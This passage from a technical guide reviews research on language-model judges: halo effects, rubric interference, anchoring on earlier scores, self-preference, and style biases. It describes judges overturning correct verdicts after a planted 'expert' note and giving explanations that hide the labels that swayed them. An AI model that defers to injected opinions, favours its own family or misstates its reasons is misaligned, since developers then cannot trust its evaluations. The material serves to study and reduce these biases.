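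Marks that agree less with each other are a good sign here. *halo effect and decorrelating error* (2021) quotes the general principle behind the method: "decorrelate error". Suppose each of four marks is typically off by one point. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the total is typically off by two points. If the marker makes the same error four times, the total is off by four.

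### Halo and real correlation

Thorndike's argument works because physique and intelligence are largely unrelated, but most criteria in a rubric are related. An agent that checks eligibility carefully probably does arithmetic carefully too. Ratings can therefore correlate simply because the qualities do, an objection that Cooper raised in a 1981 review of research on halo and that later critics have repeated.

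Measuring halo therefore requires a reference score for each criterion, ideally from careful people who marked the criteria separately. If sᵢⱼ is the judge's score for item i on criterion j, and rᵢⱼ is the reference score, the judge's error is

eᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ

Halo error is the correlation between the judge's errors on different criteria, averaged over all pairs of criteria:

halo = mean of corr(eⱼ, eₖ) over all pairs j < k

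A positive value means that when the judge scores an item too high on one criterion, it tends to score that item too high on the others. In this constructed example, two judges each score four runs from 1 to 5 for procedure and for clarity of the reply. Each cell lists the procedure score first.

| Judge | Run | Reference | Judge's scores | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | +1, +1 |
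| A | 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A | 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |
| A | 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 4 | +1, 0 |
| B | 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | +1, +1 |
| B | 6 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| B | 7 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | +1, −1 |
| B | 8 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | −1, +1 |

For both judges, the scores for procedure and clarity correlate at exactly 0.5. In judge A's runs the two qualities are unrelated, but its errors on them correlate at 0.71, so the correlation in its scores comes from a halo effect. In judge B's runs the two qualities always go together. Judge B makes many errors, but their correlation is zero, so it has no halo effect.

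The reference scores can also have a halo effect. If the human graders were too generous to a run on every criterion, a judge that scored the run correctly would appear too harsh on every criterion. Its apparent errors would then correlate across criteria, even though the halo effect was in the reference scores.

### Twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a similar method to look for halo in language models. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. In each call, the model gave a separate score for each of the exam's five official competencies, without writing out any reasoning.

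The audit compared these scores with the predictions of a statistical model, not directly with human marks. The model predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The audit measured halo as the average correlation between the parts of the five scores that the model doesn't explain.

Halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. At the average, a judge's deviation on one competency accounts for about 7% of the variation in its deviation on another, compared with about 24% at 0.49. Newer models did not reliably show less halo. It fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite.

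The raw correlations between the judges' scores were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli attributes them mainly to real links between the competencies and doesn't count them as evidence of halo. This is Cooper's objection, and it applies whenever a judge's scores for different criteria are correlated.

Even the lower figures may overstate the problem. The statistical model gives each essay a single level of quality, estimated from all the scores it received. If a judge rates an essay higher overall than the other raters do, the judge's scores will probably be above the predicted scores on all five competencies. The calculation counts that as halo, even if the judge is right about the essay.

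### Whether people do better

The audit, including its planned comparison, seemed to show that machine judges are more prone to halo than people. Sunkavalli compared the twelve judges with the trained raters of two sets of English essays. The raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, or 0.148 overall. The judges averaged 0.264, and the difference was slightly more than the 0.10 that the plan required.

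But the language-model judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had scored English essays on other traits. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the model judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and calculated the halo effect for both groups together.

| | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
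| First set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this check, no language-model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters, so the claim that models are worse than people in this respect is no longer supported.

The opposite claim isn't secure either. The human raters' halo on the first set rose from nearly nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 when the calculation changed, although their scores stayed the same. This is probably because eleven judges now outnumbered two people, so the estimated quality of each essay mostly reflected the judges' opinions. A person who disagreed with them about an essay would then deviate in the same direction on every trait and appear to have a strong halo. Sunkavalli also ran the check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open.

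Comparing a judge with itself avoids most of these difficulties. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the ENEM essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that scoring competencies in the same call causes some of the halo, but the experiment was small and unplanned, and it doesn't show that the separate scores were closer to the human ones.

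The remaining halo may partly be ordinary disagreement about the essays. It may also come from the essay itself, which separate calls can't prevent. An elegant opening can inflate the grammar score in one call and the argument score in another, even if the judge is never shown its own scores.

### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as having mutually independent criteria. A designer can write criteria that are independent, but the verdicts may still influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) turns this into a precise test. For a conversation c, a set of criteria R and a judge M, the verdict on criterion r should satisfy

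M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all sets R and R′ that contain r

A judge should give the same verdict on a criterion no matter which other criteria are in the prompt. The researchers call a violation of this rule "rubric interference." The work under review stays the same, so real links between the qualities can't explain a changed verdict. The test therefore avoids Cooper's objection.

They describe four ways of changing the set:

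| Test | What changes | Which verdicts to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | One criterion alone becomes the full list | Separate and joint |
| Subsetting | A short list becomes a longer one | Those on the criteria in both lists |
| Reordering | The criteria appear in a different order | Those from each order |
| Noise | Criteria from unrelated conversations join the list | Those before and after the addition |

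Expansion gave the most striking result. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B's separate and joint verdicts agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. The data split implies a test set of about 50 conversations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

The figure also sounds worse than it is, because a single changed verdict makes a whole conversation count as a mismatch. Verdicts on individual criteria agreed 88.7% of the time. If a conversation had nine criteria and each verdict independently had that chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only about 34% of the time.

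An 11% rate of changed verdicts is still a problem, but halo may not be the main cause. Agreement was 90.0% when the researchers only reordered the criteria and 89.2% when they added unrelated ones. Reordering keeps the same criteria in the prompt, so much of the disagreement may come from a general sensitivity to prompt changes. The models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation. But if the repeats used the same setting as the main tests, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, near-identical answers were almost guaranteed, and a borderline verdict could still flip after any change to the prompt.

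A halo effect should pull verdicts towards each other, but judging criteria together can also push them apart. In one published example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately. When it judged them together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality.

The effect of putting more criteria in one call varied by dataset. On ResearchQA, where judges score scientific answers from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the call and 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, its agreement was 89.5% with two criteria and 88.4% with eight, so splitting a long list into pairs would have raised it very little.

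### Training the interference away

The researchers also trained judges to resist interference, using each model's own separate judgements as the target. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model judges all the criteria in one call and writes a short analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program cuts this text into one part per criterion.
3. A second copy of the model, which changes only slowly during training, processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt and calculates how likely each word is.
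4. Training shifts the first model's word probabilities in the joint call towards those of the second copy.

A second training target, with a weight of 0.4, keeps the verdicts and layout close to the slow copy's own joint output. Without it, the models soon stopped producing output in the required format. The researchers also shuffled the criteria and added irrelevant ones during training.

The table shows the share of items on which separate and joint verdicts fully agreed, before and after training. FLASK is a set of general tasks with three fixed criteria.

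| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

Training helped in every case except the 36% result. But these results all measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. The researchers treat the separate verdicts as free of interference, but acknowledge that these verdicts can be mistaken and that related criteria can sometimes give the judge useful context.

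Their comparison with another judge, GPT-4.1, suggests that this happens. The next table gives each model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on the HealthBench criteria.

| Judge | Separate | Joint | Joint, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged all the criteria together. Training then lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement to roughly the level of its separate verdicts, so the model became more consistent but, by this measure, less accurate. GPT-4.1 is also a language model and can be wrong, and the test set is small. Still, the table doesn't justify assuming that separate verdicts are correct.

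The method requires access to the model's weights, so designers who rent a judge from a provider can't use it. It also made the judges write more, which offsets some of the saving from joint calls. Qwen3-8B's output on HealthBench, for example, grew from 405 to 611 tokens. The four tests are more widely useful because anyone can run them on any judge.

### Accuracy with one criterion per call

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the verdicts from both methods with human labels. They used three fast, lower-priced judges from current model families: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of essays, answers and dialogues, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in one call.

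This produced 27 comparisons of accuracy. In 16, the two methods were within five points of each other. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. With the whole rubric, Luna was 5.3 points less accurate on a set of answers to everyday questions, and Gemini was 4.5 points less accurate on a set of assistant replies. But on essays by learners of English, the whole rubric made Luna 5.9 points more accurate and Gemini 6.1. Only the two gains on the essays remained statistically significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

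| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the same whole-rubric calls ran again | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy gain from the whole rubric, all sets | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Cost of separate calls relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

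Judging by the second row, more than half of the changed verdicts in the first would probably have changed if the researchers had simply run the judge again. On the subset of items they reran, the choice of method accounted for 9.5 points of disagreement for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two main runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also explain some of this disagreement. Anyone testing for interference needs the same kind of rerun to distinguish an effect of the other criteria from ordinary variation.

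The gains on the learner essays are surprising if joint judging causes halo. A partial explanation is that Luna scored less harshly with the whole rubric, averaging 1.05 levels below the human raters, compared with 1.28 levels below with separate calls. Its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 19.4% for phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion, which would happen if its scores for different traits moved closer together.

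Another possible explanation is that the human labels contain halo. If people let their impression of an essay affect all its marks, a judge that does the same will match them better. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, so both explanations remain guesses. But if the human labels do contain halo, agreement with them is a poor test of whether separate calls help.

### From criteria to steps

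These experiments varied how many criteria the judge scored in one call, but not how many steps. The comparisons by Do and colleagues and by Mittal and Arike don't isolate the effect of sharing a call, because they also changed what the judge saw or had to find. The case for giving each step its own call therefore rests mostly on an analogy with the results for criteria.

The effect may well be larger when steps are judged together. Judging a run of 30 steps on four criteria in a single call requires 120 verdicts, while the interference study never requested more than ten. The ResearchQA result suggests that longer lists can make the problem worse.

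But steps depend on one another far more than criteria do. If the support agent looks up the wrong order, it will probably refund the wrong order, and a judge that fails both steps is right to do so. A joint call may help, because the judge can see that both failures come from one mistake. With separate calls, the judge scores each step without seeing its verdicts on the others, so the same mistake can count against the agent several times.

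In a fair test, the designer would show the judge the whole run every time and change only whether it scores one step or several per call. The designer would then compare the verdicts with expert labels and check whether errors on neighbouring steps correlate more strongly when the steps are scored together. Repeating identical calls would show how much the verdicts vary by chance.

A second test can separate halo from real dependence by changing one step without affecting whether another is correct. In the refund run, the agent could fail twice to find the order before finding it. Everything from the return policy onwards stays the same, so $108 is still the right refund. If the verdict on the amount becomes harsher only in the joint condition, the shared call is the cause. If it becomes harsher in both conditions, the judge is reacting to the failed searches, and separate calls won't help.

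### What separate calls cost

Judging a run of 30 steps on four criteria takes 120 calls if each call returns one verdict. Judging all four criteria for a step in the same call reduces this to 30. Judging one criterion across all the steps in each call, much as Kahneman marked his exams, takes four calls, and judging everything together takes one.

Cost does not rise in proportion to the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch made 4.9 times as many calls when they judged criteria separately, but paid between 1.23 and 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost came from the judges' output, and a judge has to write about every criterion whether or not the criteria share a call.

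Splitting step judging into separate calls is more expensive, because each call may have to include a long prefix. The following estimate assumes 500 tokens per step, 1,000 tokens of instructions and 150 tokens of output per verdict. A call about a single step includes only the run up to that step. The estimate uses the Luna prices implied by Rao and Callison-Burch's figures: $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

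| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict separate | 120 | 1,050,000 | 23.2 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Four criteria together for each step | 30 | 262,500 | 7.4 cents | 3.1 cents |
| All steps together for each criterion | 4 | 64,000 | 3.4 cents | 2.7 cents |
| Everything together | 1 | 16,000 | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents |

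With caching, the provider stores the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For Luna the discount is about 90%, although storing new text costs a little extra. In the estimate, caching cuts the cost of 120 calls by four fifths. The real saving would be smaller, because stored text expires and calls sent at the same time can't reuse each other's text. The estimate also doesn't include the extra output from separate calls. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested wrote about 50% more when each criterion had its own call.

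The saving from caching depends on the order of the prompt. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the criterion came before the text under review, so the prompts shared little beyond the opening instructions, and Luna's provider charged full price for the text in nearly every call. A step judge's prompt should therefore start with the fixed instructions, followed by the trajectory in its original order and then the criterion. A shorter view of the trajectory assembled for one criterion benefits less from caching, but it also has less text to pay for.

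In the two cheapest arrangements, each call covers all the steps, so the judge sees how the run ended. To hide later steps, a designer must use either 30 calls or 120. The difference in cost is 1.5 cents per run with ideal caching and about 16 cents without it.

Whether to judge criteria together should depend on what the scores are for. If the developer only needs an overall score, judging the four criteria for a step together is reasonable, since Rao and Callison-Burch found little difference in accuracy. If the developer wants to know whether an agent skips checks or miscalculates amounts, a halo effect would make those failures harder to tell apart, so separate calls are worth paying for, as Anthropic's guide also advises. A cheaper compromise for the refund is to check the order number and amount with code, give the eligibility question its own call, and judge any remaining criteria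 in one shared call, changing their order from run to run.

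## Earlier scores, author labels and hints in the judge's prompt

Verdicts made in separate calls are still not independent if the prompt for one includes an earlier opinion of the work. A pipeline that sends rejected work back for revision may include the last score in the next prompt. The prompt may also contain other information that isn't part of the work, such as a flag from a cheaper model that screened the run or a log that names the model that wrote each step.

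### A score from an earlier round

People who estimate a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score has a similar effect on judges. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

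- The prompt contained nothing about earlier rounds.
- The prompt described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described it as a revision and added an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text. They did not tell the judges this. The table compares the third condition with the first, over about 192,000 calls in all.

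| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The average drop was 0.05 for code reviews and about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers. This may be because code gives a judge more to check, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

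The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the third condition added an attempt number too. The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the prior score matters. When GPT-4.1 graded one story, a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, as if only the fact of an earlier failure mattered. But on one summary, the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, which looks like ordinary anchoring.

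A judge has some reason to take into account an earlier score that appears genuine. But its verdict then partly repeats that score, and the developer mistakenly counts the two as independent opinions.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the same summary, again with GPT-4.1. One prompt told the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring (chain-of-thought), and the other told it to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

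| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but a judge shown any prior score still gave the summary a lower score.

The warning worked better in a second experiment, which used human-labelled messages from a company's compliance system. GPT-4.1 reviewed 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly. A false "earlier label" in the prompt cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was there. The experiment tested only one model on one task, and the 95% interval still includes a loss of five points.

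In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the classifier's label and only 11.3% when it could. Showing GPT-4.1 the label roughly halved the number of mistakes it caught, which matters because developers usually add a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes.

### A note that contradicts the evidence

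Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a judge resists a misleading hint when it has tools to check the facts. They used four judges on three task sets from AJ-Bench and two benchmarks of programming and terminal work. Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a sentence added to the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

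The sentence overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every dataset, and as many as 40% in the worst case. Across all five datasets, it overturned 18% of the correct verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study's main judge.

In one case an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge queried the database, confirmed all 200 rows and answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it ran much the same checks, confirmed all 200 rows again and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it deferred to the expert and answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70. The two numbers measure confidence in opposite verdicts, so the change is much larger than a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 suggests.

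In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In the rest, it invented evidence or stopped searching too early. These shares are approximate because a panel of three models classified the reversals, and Opus 4.7 was on the panel and had the casting vote. If they are roughly right, better tools would not have prevented most of these errors, since the judge already had the facts it needed.

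The note's wording mattered a great deal. In a related test on Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that the run contained specific errors had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for them. Notes worded with "definitely" had more effect than those with "might", and claims from an expert had more effect than claims from another language model. But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about a tenth of correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success.

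Brown and colleagues nevertheless argue against hiding such notes, because they also led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the judge or the note is usually right when they disagree. The note in the experiment always contradicted the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge was wrong. At these rates, the instruction improves the results if p, the share of disagreements in which the judge is right, is above 58% (where 13p exceeds 18(1 − p)). Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from the judge investigating better, and in the rest it reached the right verdict without any real improvement in its checking.

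A step judge can score the refund without seeing the note. A program then compares the judge's verdict with the reviewer's flag and sends disagreements to a person. The shop still benefits from the note, because it gets two independent opinions and knows where they differ.

### Reasons that leave out the label

The judge's explanation in the database case included the fact that it was deferring to the expert, but often a judge's explanation gives no sign of what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers to everyday questions and pairs of short stories, with 100 pairs of each. They added a sentence about each text's origin or date, then swapped the sentences and ran the comparison again.

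| Judge and material | Labels compared | Chose the first text when it had the first label | Chose the first text when it had the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini, answers | Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert / unknown source | 62% | 44% |
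| Gemini, stories | Human / language model | 83% | 61% |

Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, too small to mean much with 100 pairs, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. No explanation in any condition mentioned a label, and the judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question could be sensible, since a 1950 answer may be out of date, but the judge should then have given that as a reason.

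A label can also influence the wording of a judge's explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of paraphrased summaries with the same content, labelling one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. Where the labels didn't change the verdict, the wording still leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, by an automatic measure. For the other three models it was 10% or less.

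Tapwal and colleagues also showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, and the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some of those changes may have come from asking again, because no condition had the judges reconsider without new labels. When the judges first had to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. This procedure also made them declare most pairs a tie, which was correct for these summaries, but a judge that declares too many ties would look just as stable.

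The study reports no confidence intervals, and the remedy may not carry over to stronger judges. Brown and colleagues tried a similar remedy with Sonnet 4.6, requiring it to cite an observed fact for every requirement before it could mark a run as passed. Harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%.

A written explanation is still useful when it makes claims that someone can check. If the judge passes the refund because "step 2 confirmed eligibility", a developer can open step 2, see that it only looked up the order, and discard the verdict. If the judge writes that it relied on a reviewer's opinion, the developer knows that the prompt contained something it shouldn't have. But an explanation that mentions only the evidence doesn't show that the evidence decided the verdict. To learn whether a label mattered, the developer has to change it and run the judge again.

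### When the judge grades its own model's work

A judge may also favour work by the model it runs on, which researchers call self-preference. This could happen because the judge recognises the model's style or because the prompt names the author. The judge could also appear to favour that work because it really is better.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the label from the style by having ten models choose sentences instead of writing them. Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. Because every selection came from the same list, no model could recognise its own phrasing. The same ten models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

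Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. This doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary text, where a judge may recognise its own style.

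The author label alone did affect scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, then described each one either as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed the effect, and six both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

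In a follow-up with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Because the bias can raise some scores and lower others, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same constant from every score.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 scientific requests from users of a commercial platform and had three models score the results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being evaluated. The researchers replaced directory names with coded identifiers and deleted the names of models and vendors from the agents' text. They also withheld the cost per token, because prices can identify a vendor. They left the writing style unchanged, which could still hint at which model produced the text.

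They then measured what was left with this formula:

excess = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the judge's average score for its own runs, and B is its average for the other models' runs. C and D are the other two judges' averages for the same two groups. Calculating (A − B) − (C − D) removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its work. The published averages imply that Sol gave its own runs 7.90 and the others 5.05, while the other two judges gave them 8.11 and 6.09. Sol's excess is therefore (7.90 − 5.05) − (8.11 − 6.09), or 0.83 points, compared with only 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

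That 0.83 was enough to decide first place. Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, because it gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, second, while the others ranked it fourth.

Sol might have recognised the style of its own family, or it might have different standards. The three judges flagged exaggerated claims in 33% of their assessments of Claude Opus 5, compared with 6% for Sol and 10% for Luna. A model trained to avoid exaggeration could honestly penalise it heavily in other models' work. But Sol assigned some of those flags itself, so they aren't independent evidence that its standards differ. Brueckner and colleagues accept that their design can't distinguish recognition from honest disagreement. In either case, a judge that shares the agent's standards is likely to miss the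 faults those standards allow.

### Hiding only the number

Judges could read each other's comments but not each other's scores, in case an earlier score biases them. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Consensus* with pairs of judges that discussed Korean essays and news summaries over several rounds. One judge was told to be strict and the other to be lenient, and the final score was the average of their two scores. The table gives the error against human scores on a five-point scale, averaged over six models, so lower is better.

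| Arrangement | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with discussion | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 |

Hiding the scores made the results worse. The judges could still see each other's comments, so the strict judge's criticism could still influence the lenient one, and the scores seem to have helped them converge. The strict role caused most of the harm. On the essays, people gave an average of 3.49 and a single judge 3.35, but the strict and lenient pair gave 2.90 with visible scores and 2.77 without them.

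The judge that saw neither scores nor comments did best, so this result supports removing both from the prompt, not just the scores. If a refund prompt leaves out "2 out of 5" but keeps "the agent paid carelessly", it still gives the second judge the first judge's opinion.

### What to remove from the refund prompt

Suppose the shop's software has added all of the following to the record before the judge scores step 4. The examples are constructed.

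| Text in the record | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| "Step 3: passed" from the previous judge call | Start a new conversation for each verdict and store the scores elsewhere |
| "Attempt 2, prior score 2.5" | Delete the whole line, including the attempt number |
| "The agent paid carelessly", from another judge | Delete it, as with a score |
| "Pre-screened: likely policy violation" | Keep it out of the prompt and compare it with the verdict afterwards |
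| The name of the model that ran the support desk | Replace it with "the agent" |
| "I approve this return", from a supervisor before the refund | Keep it, because the rubric accepts it as evidence of eligibility |

The last row is the exception, and an automatic filter could easily get it wrong. A supervisor's approval is an opinion, but the agent had it before paying and was entitled to rely on it, so the judge needs to see it. If one agent reviews another's work during the run and the reviewed agent acts on the review, the judge needs that review too. The judge's prompt should leave out any opinion that was added after the step or that the agent never saw.

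Starting a fresh conversation for each verdict doesn't have to cost much more if the prompts share a cached opening that contains no earlier verdict.

If a reviewer's flag points to a real kind of fault, the designer can turn it into a neutral question and ask that question about every refund. The rubric already contains such a question for skipped eligibility checks.

The judges should come from more than one model family, and preferably none from the agent's own. If the support agent runs on a GPT model, the shop could use a Claude model and a Gemini model as judges and have a person review the refunds they disagree on. Brueckner and colleagues recommend either excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. If the shop has only one judge, it can at least avoid using that judge's scores to compare the judge's own family with others. A mixed panel still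 needs a clean prompt. Brown and colleagues tested four judges from three families, and the same false note misled all of them.

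## Length, style and leniency

A prompt without labels or earlier scores still contains the agent's own words. An agent often explains a tool call in a sentence or two, and these explanations can vary in length, confidence and whether they include a citation. Such differences can change the judge's verdict even though they don't affect whether the step was right.

### Two versions of the refund

Either of these constructed texts could accompany the refund in step 4. In both cases, the agent has taken the same three steps and makes the same call for $108.

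- **Plain:** "Order total $120, less the 10% restocking fee of $12. Refunding $108."
- **Elaborate:** "The order total is $120, and the restocking fee of 10% comes to exactly $12. Deducting this $12 from the total of $120 leaves precisely $108. I am therefore fully confident that $108 is the correct amount under our restocking terms, and I am issuing it now."

The second version repeats the calculation, sounds more confident and appeals to the shop's terms. It doesn't claim that the order qualifies, because that would change the content as well as the style. Under the refund rubric, both versions should pass on the amount and fail on eligibility. But the confident wording may lead the judge to pass the second version on eligibility, and the repetition may lead it to fail that version on the amount.

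To measure the effect, a designer writes many such pairs, judges both versions and counts the verdicts that differ. Some would have differed anyway, so the designer also judges the plain version a second time and subtracts:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the new style − share changed by a simple repeat

Suppose 40 of 200 verdicts change with the elaborate version and 12 change on a repeat. The excess is 20% − 6%, or 14 percentage points. Counting changes toward leniency and harshness separately helps, because 20 of each would leave the average score unchanged.

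### The 2024 catalogue and its rerun

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark, CALM, in *Justice or Prejudice?*, which is also the source of the test of broken reasoning. CALM covers twelve biases, including preferences for longer answers, for an emotional tone and for answers with citations. For most biases, the judge chooses between two answers, then chooses again after another model has padded one of the answers or a template has added a line to the prompt. The main measure is the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same, not adjusted for chance.

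Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve tests in October 2026 and used the excess instead. They compared two language-model judges from 2024, five from 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They also added padding and citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge that penalizes padding looks accurate if only the worse answer is ever padded.

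The table shows how often the judges chose the better answer before and after the change.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Five language models of 2026 (median) | Eight decision models (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | 86% → 72% | 97% → 98% | 99% → 99% |
| Padding on the better answer | 86% → 95% | 97% → 85% | 99% → 94% |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | 87% → 82% | 97% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
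| Emotional tone on the better answer | 87% → 71% | 97% → 30% | 99% → 42% |
| Citation on the worse answer | 59% → 47% | 67% → 89% | 66% → 81% |
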